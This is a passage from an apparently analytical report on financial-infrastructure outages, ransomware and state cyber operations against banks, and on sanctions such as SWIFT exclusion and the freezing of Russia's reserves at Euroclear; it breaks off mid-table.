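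Most of the remaining payments went through that evening and overnight, but some arrived too late for banks to process on time the next day. More than 15,000 people in Greece, mostly elderly or poor, waited for welfare payments, and many in Austria waited for wages and pensions. One Dutch broker said some of his clients had to pay interest on loans they never received.

The ECB had ruled out foul play by the end of the day, Business Day (2025) reported. Ruling it out quickly mattered because banks that expect a repaired system to keep working have little reason to hoard cash.

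T2's predecessor had a similar failure in October 2020. According to Finextra, its backup did not start, so operators had to move the whole system to another region, which they finished at about 10:30pm. In the summer of 2026, a software update caused two brief outages of T2 within eight days. The Paypers (2026) reports that the second lasted about 40 minutes.

The operators in all of these longer outages had backups, but these either did not start, came from the same place as the main system, or went unused while staff worked out what was wrong. DTCC's aim of restoring its core systems within two hours therefore looks demanding. Diagnosis caused much of the delay in Frankfurt and Chicago, and a backup does not help until staff know they need it.

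### One update on millions of computers

Market institutions also share software with one another and with the rest of the economy. On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that, by Microsoft's estimate, crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. These were fewer than 1% of all Windows devices, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals, broadcasters and banks, because CrowdStrike's customers are large organisations.

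CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but technicians had to restart and repair many of the crashed machines one at a time. Ten days later, CrowdStrike said about 99% of its customers' Windows machines were running again.

The effect on markets was small. The London Stock Exchange's news service had trouble publishing company announcements, and some bank employees could not log in, but trading in London and New York continued. The incident is this section's best example of one cause reaching thousands of firms within minutes, since the other accidents each began at a single site or operator. It was also unusually easy to diagnose because CrowdStrike knew what it had sent, and the company could tell everyone how to remove it.

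### Ransomware at ION and ICBC

Criminals have caused outages too. In August 2020, attackers flooded the New Zealand stock exchange's website with traffic. The exchange shut down trading because it could not publish important company announcements on the site, according to Insurance Journal. Like Nasdaq in 2013, it halted trading because investors could not all get the same information.

At the end of January 2023, ransomware struck ION Trading UK, which supplies software that brokers and banks use to process derivatives trades. Ransomware makes a victim's files unusable until the victim pays. The suspected attacker was LockBit, a criminal gang with ties to Russia. ION's customers, including firms that clear hundreds of billions of dollars of transactions a day, had to process trades by hand.

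The broker StoneX said it could not carry out the usual checks on payments and transfers, which delayed its clearing, as Kotidis and Schreft note in their study of a different attack. The American derivatives regulator also had to postpone its weekly report on traders' positions because some firms could not send accurate data on time. The exchanges and CCPs kept working, and US officials said they saw no systemic risk.

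On 8 November 2023, ransomware hit ICBC Financial Services, the New York brokerage of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, the largest bank in the world. The brokerage clears and settles Treasury trades for other firms and lends against Treasuries in the repo market. LockBit was the suspect, as it had been in the ION attack.

The brokerage settled its trades through BNY Mellon, the American bank now called BNY. The electronic link between them was soon cut, but accounts differ about who cut it. According to Reuters, as summarised in PYMNTS's *ICBC Subsidiary Disconnects From Electronic Settlement Platform Amid Cyberattack*, the brokerage disconnected itself. People briefed on the matter told the NZ Herald that BNY cut the link and refused to restore it until an outside party had certified that it was safe.

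Without the link, the brokerage put its settlement details on a USB stick, and a messenger carried it across Manhattan. BNY then settled the trades manually. The brokerage said it had cleared all the Treasury trades executed on the Wednesday of the attack and the repo trades from the next day, according to SecurityWeek.

For a time the brokerage also owed BNY $9 billion for unsettled trades, many times its own net capital. A firm that settles trades for others usually pays for the securities it receives with money from those it delivers, and its settlement bank lends it the difference during the day. If the deliveries stop, the firm still owes the loan. According to a Reuters article in the South China Morning Post, the brokerage's parent bank in China put new capital into the unit to help repay the debt. In the three-bank example, a central bank loan kept payments moving, but here a commercial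 bank provided the credit and the parent helped repay it. A brokerage without a rich parent might have failed while its computers were down.

Other firms felt some of the effects. Failed deliveries of Treasuries in repo trades rose from $25.5 billion to $62.2 billion in a day, according to figures collected by Finadium. That was the highest level since March of that year, but small in a repo market worth trillions of dollars. The Federal Reserve kept Fedwire open late at BNY's request, and repo trading also continued for a few extra hours.

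On the Thursday, the US Treasury sold $24 billion of 30-year bonds in one of the weakest auctions in a decade. Some traders blamed the attack, but demand for long bonds depends on many other things, so one bad auction doesn't show whether they were right. Janet Yellen, then Treasury secretary, said the next day that she had not seen any impact on the Treasury market. That seems right for the market as a whole, though not for every participant. *Suspected Russian hackers disrupted the market in U.S. Treasuries* (Lim, 2023) explains that traders often have relationships with several banks, so they could send their business to another one.

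The Stanford economist Darrell Duffie, who co-wrote the study of cyber runs, told Bloomberg that the attack was an example of why central clearing of Treasuries is a good idea. He said it would be much less clear how the risk of default might spread from a firm that did not clear. His argument applies when a member breaks down, not when the CCP does.

### An attack on a bank technology provider

These cases are hard to compare because nobody knows what would have happened without the outage. Kotidis and Schreft had a better test because they could compare banks disrupted by an attack with banks that had no technical problem. The attack forced a large American technology provider offline for several days, so the banks using it could not send Fedwire payments in their usual way. To keep the event confidential, Kotidis and Schreft do not name the provider, give the date or describe the attack.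 The figures below come from the March 2023 draft of their study.

More than 50 institutions used the provider. Kotidis and Schreft measured how much each bank's payments had changed from a week earlier, then compared users of the provider with non-users that paid the same bank on the same day. This kept a quiet day at the receiving bank from distorting the result. If users' payments to a bank fell by 50% while other banks' payments to it fell by 5%, the attack would account for about 45 percentage points of the fall.

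| Period | Fall in number of users' payments | Fall in value |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 33% | 46% |
| Middle days | 13% | 20% |
| Last day | 11% | 18% |

On the first day of the attack, only 74% of the users sent at least one payment by the close, compared with the usual 93%. They could still enter payments on a Federal Reserve website or phone them in, usually no more than three per call. Both methods need staff who are already authorised and know how to prove their identity, and some banks took hours or days to switch. More than 6% of the users did not send another payment until the attack was over.

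The users concentrated on their largest payments, which kept more money in circulation than working through the queue in order. The Federal Reserve also extended Fedwire's hours into the evening, which raised the value of users' payments on the first day by about 6 percentage points. Most of the improvement came in the middle days, when the provider had reconnected hardly any customers but more of them were using the manual methods. The improvement on the last day came from reconnection. Banks still waiting for service sent 46% less by value that day, about the same as on the first day, compared with 18% less for all users.

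The disruption stopped only 0.32% of the value of all Fedwire payments, because the users normally sent 0.7% of that value and their payments fell by 46%. If they had found no other way to pay, the full 0.7% would have stopped. Kotidis and Schreft therefore conclude that the fallbacks cut the damage by more than half.

That conclusion may be too generous. The 46% is a modelled average across pairs of banks, while the total value of users' payments fell by 72% from a week earlier. By that measure, the disruption was about 0.5% of Fedwire's value, and the fallbacks saved less than a third of the users' normal payments. Even without the fallbacks, the disruption would have been small, mostly because the largest American banks send their payments to Fedwire directly and did not need this provider. Ten banks account for 60% of all Fedwire payments.

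The shortage then spread to banks that did not use the provider, as in the models. Kotidis and Schreft measured each bank's exposure by the share of its incoming payments that usually came from the provider's users. For every extra percentage point of exposure, a bank's incoming payments fell by about 0.7% on the first day. At the average exposure of 15%, this implies a fall of roughly a tenth in incoming payments.

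These banks covered the gap in different ways depending on their size. Small banks, especially those with few reserves, became slightly more likely to borrow from the Federal Reserve. For those that did not borrow from other institutions, the likelihood rose by about half a percentage point at average exposure. Somewhat larger banks borrowed in the market, and the very largest used their own reserves. Many also sent payments in the evening to make up for delays during the day. As a result, the banks sent nearly as much as usual, and the shortage did not reach a third group of banks.

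This outcome was milder than the hoarding in the New York Fed simulations would suggest. The exposed banks borrowed or drew on their reserves to keep paying, much as B did in the example when the central bank lent it 20. But they were missing only perhaps a tenth of their incoming payments. The largest banks also received less from users, but they never lost their own access to Fedwire. The study cannot show whether banks would have been as willing to pay in a larger crisis.

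In the draft, Kotidis and Schreft found that a user's size made almost no difference to how well it coped. In the final version, published in 2025, they conclude that large banks coped better. Their other main results stayed the same, including that the effects spread to other banks and that longer hours helped.

### How a deliberate attack would differ

Eisenbach and colleagues (2025) point out that attackers choose the target and timing of a cyberattack. Accidents happen on quiet days and busy ones, and to minor systems as well as major ones. CME's outage, for example, fell on an American holiday by chance. The average accident is therefore likely to be milder than an attack by someone who wants to do damage.

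After an accident, there is also no attacker to interfere with repairs. Once the ECB's staff had identified the broken hardware, the fault did not change while they moved to the backup. An intruder who still had access, whether a person or an AI agent, could react to what the defenders did, and operators would have to consider that possibility even if it was not happening. BNY therefore wanted outside certification before it reconnected a client whose computers might have been working properly. The unnamed technology provider also took its own systems offline when it discovered the attack. Part of the outage in a cyberattack is a precaution that lasts until other firms are satisfied that the danger has passed.

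The CrowdStrike update spread faster than most attacks could, but it did the same thing everywhere and stopped spreading when the company withdrew it. CrowdStrike also published instructions for removing it, which an attacker would not do. Recovery would probably have taken longer if every firm had first had to work out what had happened.

The most important difference is that, as far as is publicly known, the records of who owed what survived all of these incidents, even though people could not use a system for a time. The workarounds depended on those records. BNY could settle from the details on ICBC's USB stick, and T2 could clear its queue overnight because the queued payments were genuine. The nearest thing to an integrity failure was the ECB's mistaken belief that its database contained an error, which kept the backup out of use for much of the day. None of these cases shows how long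 it would take to rebuild records that someone had altered.

The criminal cases are closer to a state attack than the accidents are, because someone caused them deliberately. The workarounds still held, which shows that a capable intruder can disable an important firm without bringing down the market around it. But a ransomware gang makes money by charging victims for recovery. It has little to gain from destroying records beyond repair, and may lose future ransoms if victims learn that paying does not help. A government that wanted disruption for its own sake would not have these reasons to leave recovery possible.

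## What states have done to other countries' financial systems

Governments have spied on foreign banks, stolen from them and disabled them. The disruptive operations mostly hit individual banks, for hours or days, in countries the attacker was fighting or openly hostile to. No state is publicly known to have disabled a major central counterparty (CCP), securities depository or central bank payment system, though an attack on Iran's banks in June 2026 came fairly close.

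The table lists the main computer operations. Iran, North Korea, Russia and China generally deny the ones that officials blame on them.

| Case | Aim | State named | Who named it | Effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US banks, 2011–2013 | Disruption | Iran | US Justice Department | Bank websites unreachable | At least 176 days of attacks |
| South Korean banks, March 2013 | Disruption | North Korea | South Korean government | Branches and cash machines down | Hours to days |
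| NotPetya, June 2017 | Disruption | Russia | US, UK and allies | Computers wiped at banks and many other firms | Days to weeks |
| Ukrainian banks, February 2022 | Disruption | Russia | US and UK | Apps and online payments down | Hours |
| Bank Sepah and Nobitex, June 2025 | Disruption | Israel (unconfirmed) | Iranian state media, analysts | Bank services down, crypto destroyed | Days to weeks |
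| Iranian banks, June 2026 | Disruption | None officially | Press suspects Israel | Cards, apps and cash machines down | About three weeks, on and off |
| Bangladesh Bank, February 2016 | Theft | North Korea | US Justice Department | $81 million lost | A few days |
| Binance, October 2026 | Theft | North Korea | FBI, US Secret Service | $6.3 billion taken | About 20 minutes, then days of closure |
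| US Treasury, 2024 | Espionage | China | US government | Access to senior officials' computers | Unclear |
| Associated Press hoax, April 2013 | False news | Supporters of Syria's government | US Justice Department | US shares fell about 1% | Minutes |

### Disruption from 2011 to 2022

Between late 2011 and mid-2013, floods of internet traffic repeatedly made the websites of large US banks unreachable. In 2016 the US Justice Department charged seven Iranians over the attacks and said their employers, two private companies, had worked for the Iranian government. The department counted 46 victims, most of them financial firms. At times, hundreds of thousands of customers could not reach their accounts online, and responding to the attacks cost the victims tens of millions of dollars. The victims included Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange, but the floods did not stop trading.

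An attack on 20 March 2013 disabled many computers at several South Korean banks and three broadcasters at almost the same time, and customers could not use some branches and cash machines. Shinhan Bank restored its service in about two hours, while Nonghyup Bank took longer. The government counted roughly 48,000 damaged machines and, three weeks later, blamed North Korea's main intelligence agency. South Korean prosecutors had already blamed the same agency for a 2011 outage at Nonghyup that lasted several days.

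On 27 June 2017, a destructive program called NotPetya hit more than 20 Ukrainian banks, as well as ministries, hospitals and shops' card terminals. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not get their files back. It then spread to companies around the world, some of which took weeks to recover. The US and British governments blamed Russia's military in February 2018, and a former White House official later put the damage at about $10 billion. The victims included Russian companies, among them the state oil company Rosneft.

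On 15 February 2022, nine days before Russia's full-scale invasion, floods of internet traffic hit two of Ukraine's largest banks, PrivatBank and Oschadbank. Customers had trouble with apps and online payments for several hours. Some also received text messages that falsely said cash machines had stopped working, which could have started a rush for cash if more people had believed them. Within three days, the US and Britain blamed Russian military intelligence.

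Ukraine's side has attacked banks too. In the first days of the war, a Ukrainian minister announced a volunteer "IT Army", whose members have flooded the websites of Russian banks with traffic. The group falls somewhere between a state's own forces and sympathetic volunteers.

### Two wars over Iran

The next disruptive attacks came during a twelve-day war between Israel and Iran. Bloomberg Government's *Iran-Israel Conflict Spreads to Hacks on Banks, Crypto* (2025) reports that Predatory Sparrow, a pro-Israel group, claimed an attack on Bank Sepah, a major state-owned Iranian bank, on 17 June 2025 and another on Nobitex, Iran's largest crypto exchange, the next day. Blockchain analysts found that the attackers had sent about $90 million of Nobitex's crypto to addresses from which nobody can recover it, which suggests that they wanted to disrupt the exchange rather than profit from the attack.

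Predatory Sparrow is widely thought to be a front for Israeli operations, according to the Swiss weekly Tachles' *Erneute Cyber-Angriffe auf iranische Banken?*, but Israel has not confirmed this. Geopolitical Monitor says that attacks reportedly by Israel effectively shut down Iran's commercial banks briefly. The think tank CSIS, in *Demystifying Iranian Cyber Operations in the U.S.-Iran Conflict*, argues that both countries put more effort into influencing opinion than into frequent destructive attacks. Both accounts may be right, since a few attacks on banks can cause a lot of disruption.

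A larger war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. This time both sides hit financial targets with explosives. Iranian drones or missiles damaged three Amazon data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, which interrupted banking and payments, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. EMARKETER's *Drone attacks on Middle East AWS facilities disrupt UAE digital services, fintechs* names Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank and Emirates NBD among the firms affected.

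On 11 March a missile destroyed Bank Sepah's digital security centre in Tehran and killed several employees. Geopolitical Monitor attributes the strike to the United States and Israel and notes that Sepah pays the salaries of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Online banking at Sepah and Bank Melli was down for a second day, according to American Banker's *Iran names US banks as targets, ratcheting up cyber threat*. Iran's military then declared that banks in the region with links to the United States or Israel were targets. Two days later, a drone caused minor damage to a building in Dubai's financial centre, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

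These strikes are good evidence that governments at war will treat banks as targets. They are weaker evidence about cyberattacks, because a missile can destroy a data centre without anyone breaking into its computers. But Iran's missiles could reach Dubai and not New York, so an attack on a bank in New York would have had to be a cyberattack. Pro-Iranian groups abroad were the most likely to try one, but Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, told clients in early March that their attacks would probably be "of low to medium significance" and that such groups often exaggerate. It also thought that Iran's own state hackers would struggle to coordinate, because the country's internet traffic had fallen to 1–4% of normal.

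### Three weeks of trouble at Iran's banks

The longest disruption began on 13 June 2026, after a ceasefire, when customers of Bank Melli, Bank Tejarat, Bank Saderat and the Export Development Bank of Iran lost access to many services. Iran's banking council said the attackers had hit communications infrastructure that the four banks share but had not deleted any data, according to Dawn's *Iran says limited cyberattack disrupts services at four banks, state media says* (2026). Officials called the attack "limited", and Xinhua's *"Limited" cyberattack disrupts 4 Iranian banks' services, no data leakage reported* (2026) reports that card payments were restored at two of the banks within a day.

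On the sixth day, mobile and online banking were still down for many customers of all four Iranian banks, who were queuing at branches, and officials had begun to describe the cause as a technical fault (bne IntelliNews' *Iran's four major banks face sixth day of service hacks* (2026)).

On 23 June another attack disrupted card payments at Melli, Saderat and Tejarat. Dawn's *Iran says card-based banking hit by cyberattack on three lenders* (2026) explains that the banks' shared technology provider, the Informatics Services Corporation, suspended all card operations at the three banks to prevent further unauthorised access. Part of the outage was therefore precautionary, as in the attack on the American technology provider that Kotidis and Schreft studied.

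A week later, some people still had not received their salaries. A customer in Isfahan told Iran International, a Saudi-affiliated outlet, that a cheque for a television had bounced although there was enough money in the account. Another suspected the banks of blocking transactions to stop people withdrawing their deposits. The National Iranian American Council's *Iran's Banking Sector Under Sustained Cyber Pressure* reports that customers also moved to unaffected banks, some of which then had short disruptions because of the extra demand. This looks like a mild version of the spread that economists have modelled, although the extra demand strained the banks' computers rather than their cash. Another attack hit systems as they were returning to service. On 6 July the central bank said there had been no new disruption.

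Nobody has established who carried out the attacks on the Iranian banks. Tachles cites an Israeli intelligence veteran who saw Predatory Sparrow's style in them. It also cites British press reports that blamed Israel. Israel did not comment, and Middle East Online's *Cyberattacks disrupt banking services at major Iranian banks* notes that Iran had not officially named a culprit. A state operation seems plausible, given the earlier attacks on Sepah, but there is little public evidence for it.

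Local conditions may also have made the outage worse. Iran had shut off most internet access for 88 days during the war, and Iranians on social media argued that this had kept the banks from installing security updates. If so, the three-week outage is a poor guide to how long a similar attack would disrupt banks elsewhere.

### Theft on behalf of North Korea

In February 2016, thieves sent forged orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to pay out $951 million from the account of Bangladesh's central bank. Banks blocked or questioned most of the orders, but $101 million left the account. Bangladesh soon recovered $20 million from Sri Lanka, while $81 million reached the Philippines and mostly disappeared. In 2018, the US Justice Department charged a North Korean programmer and said he had worked for North Korea's government.

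North Korea has since found that crypto companies are more profitable targets. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) lists thefts that the FBI attributes to one North Korean group, including $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025 and nearly $300 million from KelpDAO in April 2026. The analysis company Chainalysis puts losses to suspected North Korean hackers at more than $13 billion from 2021 to 2026. The average loss per attack rose from $50 million to $185 million over that period.

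Nearly half of the $13 billion apparently came from one theft. On 29 October 2026, hackers took $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, almost 80 times what Bangladesh lost to the Philippines. They took most of it within about 20 minutes, according to The Korea Times' *Hackers steal $6.3 bil. from Binance in record heist* (2026). Two days later, the FBI said North Korea "was responsible for the theft" (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*).

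Binance, a very large trading platform, stopped withdrawals and did not reopen until Sunday morning, more than two days after the theft. It replaced the missing coins from its own funds, and crypto companies working with the authorities froze about $3 billion of what the hackers had taken. Crypto prices fell at first and then steadied. The theft did not set off a wider collapse, partly because Binance could afford the loss.

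The thieves laundered the money so quickly that defenders struggled to keep up. Tom Robinson, a co-founder of the analysis company Elliptic, thought ordinary automation with human oversight was a more likely explanation for the speed than an AI agent. If he is right, the thieves did not need autonomous AI to launder the proceeds of the largest known theft by a state.

Even a failed theft can disrupt a bank. In 2020, US agencies described an attempted theft by North Korean hackers that left an African bank without normal cash machine and card services for almost two months. The outage was of no use to the thieves. North Korea also steals cryptocurrency, which it needs buyers for, and a lasting collapse in crypto prices would reduce the value of any it had not sold.

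### Espionage

The best-known intrusions by China were at the US Treasury. In 2024, hackers reached computers used by Janet Yellen, then Treasury secretary, and her deputy. The United States charged twelve Chinese nationals, including two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security, according to *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident* (Greig, 2026). US reports have also accused Chinese state-backed groups of breaching the department in 2025. Greig's article is about a November 2026 intrusion, for which nobody has publicly identified a culprit.

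In 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the part of the Treasury that supervises national banks, disclosed that intruders had read emails containing sensitive information about the condition of banks. It did not say who they were. JPMorgan and BNY reportedly stopped sending the agency some information electronically for a while, so even spying that does no visible damage can make institutions less willing to connect to one another.

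Hackers stole from more than 300 US organisations, including financial institutions, in a 2024 campaign, according to *What banks can do about the latest Chinese hacking campaign* (Pape, 2026). Banks were also among the targets of an espionage campaign that Anthropic said a Chinese state-sponsored group had run largely through AI.

American agencies spy on financial systems too. In 2013 Der Spiegel reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency collected data on international payments, including from Swift, the network banks use to send one another payment messages. Most public accusations of this kind come from the United States and its allies, which have large investigative agencies and rarely accuse their own agencies. The public record therefore probably overstates their adversaries' share of this activity.

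### The Associated Press hoax

Just after 1pm in New York on 23 April 2013, the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a news agency, falsely reported that there had been explosions at the White House and that President Obama was injured. The S&P 500 index of large American companies fell by almost 1%, a paper loss of about $136 billion. It recovered within minutes, after the agency and the White House denied the story.

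The Syrian Electronic Army, a hacker group that supported President Bashar al-Assad, claimed responsibility. US prosecutors charged alleged members in 2016 and said they had acted in support of the Syrian government, a weaker claim than saying the government directed them.

No market system failed that afternoon. The quotation systems correctly published the prices at which people and trading programs were dealing, but some of those people and programs were acting on a false report. Reporters could easily disprove the hoax by asking the White House, whereas a false balance in a bank's records might take days to check. The quick recovery in 2013 is therefore weak evidence that a settlement system would recover quickly from an integrity attack.

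### Why no major clearing or settlement system is on the list

The attackers' aims broadly match their interests. North Korea needs foreign currency, so it mostly steals. China has a large stake in Western markets, and the public cases against it are nearly all for espionage. The disruptive attacks came from states in or near a conflict, against financial systems they hardly depended on. Russia did not need Ukraine's banks to work, and Israel, if it was behind the attacks on Iran, did not need Iran's banks, which sanctions have cut off from most of the world.

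No state is known to have stopped a major central counterparty, depository or central bank payment system. Even the hacking spree of October 2026 produced no such case, although it hit hundreds of companies and institutions, including State Bank of India (Ma, 2026, *After the 'Black October' hacking spree, another wave of cyberattacks*).

The June 2026 attacks in Iran come closest to an exception. NIAC says the Informatics Services Corporation, which the central bank partly owns, runs the national card network and the country's electronic payment network. Payment systems count as FMI, so the attacks did disrupt market infrastructure in that sense. Customers also had trouble with transfers between banks. The central bank later said that three interbank systems, Sahab, Pol and Paya, were working normally (bne IntelliNews' *Iran central bank says no new disruption after banking cyberattack*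 (2026)), but that does not establish whether they had stopped earlier. No government has shown that a state was behind the attacks.

Restraint may be one reason there is no clearer case. A state that stopped settlement in American financial markets would hurt its own banks and trading partners, and might face retaliation. In 2003 the United States reportedly dropped a plan to attack Iraq's financial system, partly for fear that the damage would spread. This explanation is most convincing for countries with a lot invested in the financial system, such as China. It is less convincing for North Korea, although North Korea also needs markets where it can sell what it steals.

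The systems may also be too hard to disable for long. Large operators have backup sites and practised staff, so an attacker would have to do lasting damage to cause more disruption than recent accidents have. The Iranian denial-of-service attacks of 2011 to 2013 are weak evidence for this, since they lasted many months and never stopped an exchange from trading. But victims seldom announce failed attacks, so outsiders can't tell how many states have tried.

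Some cases could be secret. Iran's officials changed their account of the June 2026 outage within a week. The Jerusalem Post reported that during outages at Sepah and Melli earlier that year, the central bank said both banks were working "as usual" while a news agency close to the Revolutionary Guard described disruptions. Outages are harder to hide in open markets, because thousands of firms would notice if DTC or T2 stopped for a day. But an operator could still keep the cause secret, or not disclose an intruder it found before anything broke.

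Nasdaq's parent company found suspicious files on its American servers in 2010 and told the public several months later. It said the intruders had not reached its trading systems. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2014 that US investigators had suspected Russian state involvement and had disagreed about whether the aim was to sabotage Nasdaq or copy its technology. In 2024, US agencies said Chinese hackers had prepared for possible sabotage of communications, energy, transport and water systems. The agencies did not list finance. The hackers may have chosen not to target it, found it too hard to break into, or broken in without being detected.

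The absence of such a case is also weaker evidence of low risk than it may seem. If the chance of a state visibly disabling a major system was the same in each of the past 20 years, at *p* a year, the chance of seeing no case in that time is (1 − *p*)^20.

| Chance per year | Chance of no case in 20 years |
|---|---|
| 1% | 82% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 14% | 5% |

Twenty years without a case is therefore good evidence against a risk of 14% a year or more, but it is compatible with a risk of 5%. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, which more capable AI agents could change. If the main reason for the absence of cases is difficulty, agents that make intrusions easier and more reliable would raise the risk directly. If the main reason is restraint, agents would matter less to a state like China and more to one that has the motive but has lacked skilled staff.

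## Sanctions, frozen reserves and the motive to retaliate

Governments also disrupt foreign financial systems by ordering institutions under their authority to stop serving an enemy. The United States and its allies have cut Iranian and Russian banks off from the main network for payment messages, frozen almost half of Russia's reserves and sanctioned its main exchange. These measures may give the targets a reason to attack Western systems in return, and they leave the targets with less to lose if those systems stop working.

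### Where the power comes from

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that global networks tend to form around a few hubs, as clearing does. A government with authority over a hub can use it as a weapon in two ways, even though nobody built it for that purpose. It can watch what passes through, which the paper calls the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could see every inmate. It can also deny an enemy access, which the paper calls the chokepoint effect.

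Both have happened at SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that carries messages but doesn't hold money. If an Iranian bank wants to pay a German supplier, it sends a message asking a bank where it keeps euros to make the payment. Without SWIFT, it still has its euros, but it needs another secure way to send the instruction and a bank willing to act on it. Since the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury has also used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist finance, as newspapers revealed in 2006.

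A government needs suitable laws and agencies as well as authority over the hub. Farrell and Newman point out that the United States can collect a great deal of information from the internet but has no legal machinery for cutting other countries off from it. The EU has authority over SWIFT but could use it for sanctions only when all its members agreed. Some markets have no hub. Oil, for example, has too many sellers and routes for any one government to control.

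In this account, targeted states may withdraw from a network, build another, or try to turn the network against the states that control it. A cyberattack on a hub could be an example of the third response. Farrell and Newman don't predict which response a given state will choose, and most of their examples are of states trying to become less dependent.

### Iran and Russia lose access to SWIFT

In March 2012, SWIFT disconnected about 30 Iranian banks to comply with EU law. It reconnected many of them in 2016, after the nuclear agreement, and cut many off again in November 2018 under pressure from the United States. Iran's oil exports fell sharply in 2012, but it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to the disconnection, because the EU had also banned imports of Iranian oil and the United States was threatening foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank.

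Western politicians first discussed doing the same to Russia after it annexed Crimea in 2014. Dmitry Medvedev, then prime minister, said in January 2015 that Russia's economic "and generally any other reaction" would be without limits. The head of VTB, a large state bank, said exclusion would mean the countries were on the verge of war, or at least in a cold war.

The EU removed seven Russian banks, including VTB, from the SWIFT payment messaging network in March 2022. It initially spared Gazprombank and Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, because European companies needed them to pay for Russian energy, but it removed Sberbank that June. Russia's response was serious but economic. It used its control over its gas network to demand that European buyers pay in roubles, and it cut off several that refused.

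### Russia's reserves at Euroclear

Within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's roughly $640 billion in reserves. Euroclear, a Belgian securities depository, holds most of the frozen assets, and its share is estimated at around €190 billion.

Suppose Russia's central bank holds a German government bond worth €100 through Euroclear. When the bond matures, Germany pays Euroclear €100, which Euroclear would normally pass on. Under the freeze, Euroclear keeps the €100 and earns interest on it. The central bank still has a claim to the €100 but can't spend it. In 2024 Euroclear earned about €6.9 billion in interest on the Russian assets it held. The EU takes most of the profit for Ukraine, and the G7 countries have used this income to back $50 billion of loans.

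In December 2025 the EU made the freeze indefinite, so it no longer had to be renewed every six months. EU leaders also considered lending Ukraine much more against the frozen cash, but decided to borrow €90 billion on the markets instead. Medvedev, by then deputy chair of Russia's Security Council, had warned that Russia might treat using its assets this way as a cause for war. The Guardian reported that month that European intelligence agencies had linked Russia to the intimidation of Belgian politicians and Euroclear executives.

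The Russian central bank responded publicly by suing Euroclear. In May 2026 a Moscow court upheld its claim for 18.2 trillion roubles, or about €200 billion, and then allowed immediate enforcement, according to The Moscow Times' *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court* (2026). Russia might now ask courts in other countries to seize assets that Euroclear holds there. Many of these assets belong to Euroclear's clients, who would still expect to be repaid, so a successful claim could leave Euroclear short of money without any computer failure.

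In June Euroclear filed suit in Brussels against the central bank, arguing that the closed trial in Moscow was "fundamentally unfair" and that only Belgian courts could hear the case. On 23 July the EU changed its sanctions rules to let European courts forbid claimants from enforcing Russian judgments outside the EU, according to Kommersant's *ЦБ РФ требует изъять документы Euroclear из-за подозрений в сговоре с ЕС* (2026). In September the central bank challenged an EU regulation that prevents it from recovering the €200 billion, as the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026).

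At a hearing in Brussels in early November, lawyers for Russia's central bank complained that "miraculous changes" to the rules had dealt with points they had raised in court. They asked for a bailiff and an IT expert to collect any documents showing that Euroclear had discussed the changes with EU officials, and for a penalty of €500,000 per day of delay, up to €10 million. The Brussels Times' *Russian Central Bank takes Euroclear to court seeking documents* (2026) reports that the court will hear the case in February and March 2027.

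### The Moscow Exchange, its clearing house and its depository

On 12 June 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned the Moscow Exchange and two companies in its group: the National Clearing Centre, which is a CCP, and the National Settlement Depository. Together they handle the trading, clearing and settlement of most Russian securities. The EU had already sanctioned the depository in 2022.

The exchange stopped trading in dollars and euros the next day. A CCP must be able to pay and receive the currencies it clears. Dollar payments usually end in accounts at American banks or the Federal Reserve, which the National Clearing Centre could no longer use. Banks kept trading dollars directly with one another, and Russia's central bank began calculating its official exchange rate from their reports. Some banks at first quoted very wide gaps between buying and selling prices. Trading in shares, rouble bonds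 and yuan continued, and the yuan already accounted for more than half of the exchange's currency trading.

These sanctions show that governments already treat exchanges, CCPs and depositories as targets in a conflict. A Russian official could cite them as a precedent for attacking a Western exchange or CCP. The comparison is weak, because refusing to deal with an institution leaves its computers and records intact, and others can still use it.

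### SPFS and CIPS

Building a rival network is an old response to this kind of pressure. Farrell and Newman write that before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly on the communications that world trade relied on, and planned to use it against its enemies' economies. Germany tried to reduce its dependence on British undersea cables by developing wireless.

Russia's central bank began building a messaging system called SPFS in 2014, when the threat to cut Russia off from SWIFT first arose. By early 2024 it had more than 550 participants, including about 160 from 20 foreign countries. SWIFT connects more than 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries. SPFS works well enough for payments inside Russia, where the central bank can require banks to use it. Banks abroad risk sanctions if they join. The EU restricted the use of SPFS by its companies outside Russia in June 2024, and the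 US Treasury warned foreign banks that November that it might sanction those that joined.

China's CIPS, which opened in 2015, carries messages for cross-border yuan payments and also settles them. It processed about 175 trillion yuan in 2024, more than twice as much as in 2021. That is a little under $100 billion per working day, while CHIPS, a private American system for large dollar payments, handles nearly $2 trillion. By 2025 CIPS had more than 170 direct participants, and about 1,500 other banks used it through them. Many of these banks still use SWIFT for payment instructions, so CIPS is only partly separate from SWIFT.

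Neither project is evidence that its owner plans an attack. China would want a convenient way to settle in yuan even if it didn't fear sanctions, and Russia needed to replace services it had lost. But both systems change how much their owners would lose by carrying out an attack.

### What a state still loses after it leaves

Before the invasion, Russia received about 85% of its export revenue in dollars, euros and other currencies of countries that later imposed sanctions. By the end of 2024, the share was below 20%. Suppose Russia exports $35 billion of goods a month, and an outage delays all payments in those currencies for a month. The table shows the direct effect of the delay and the effect of a 20% fall in export prices if the outage also caused a global slump.

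| Effect on Russia | 85% in Western currencies | 18% in Western currencies |
|---|---|---|
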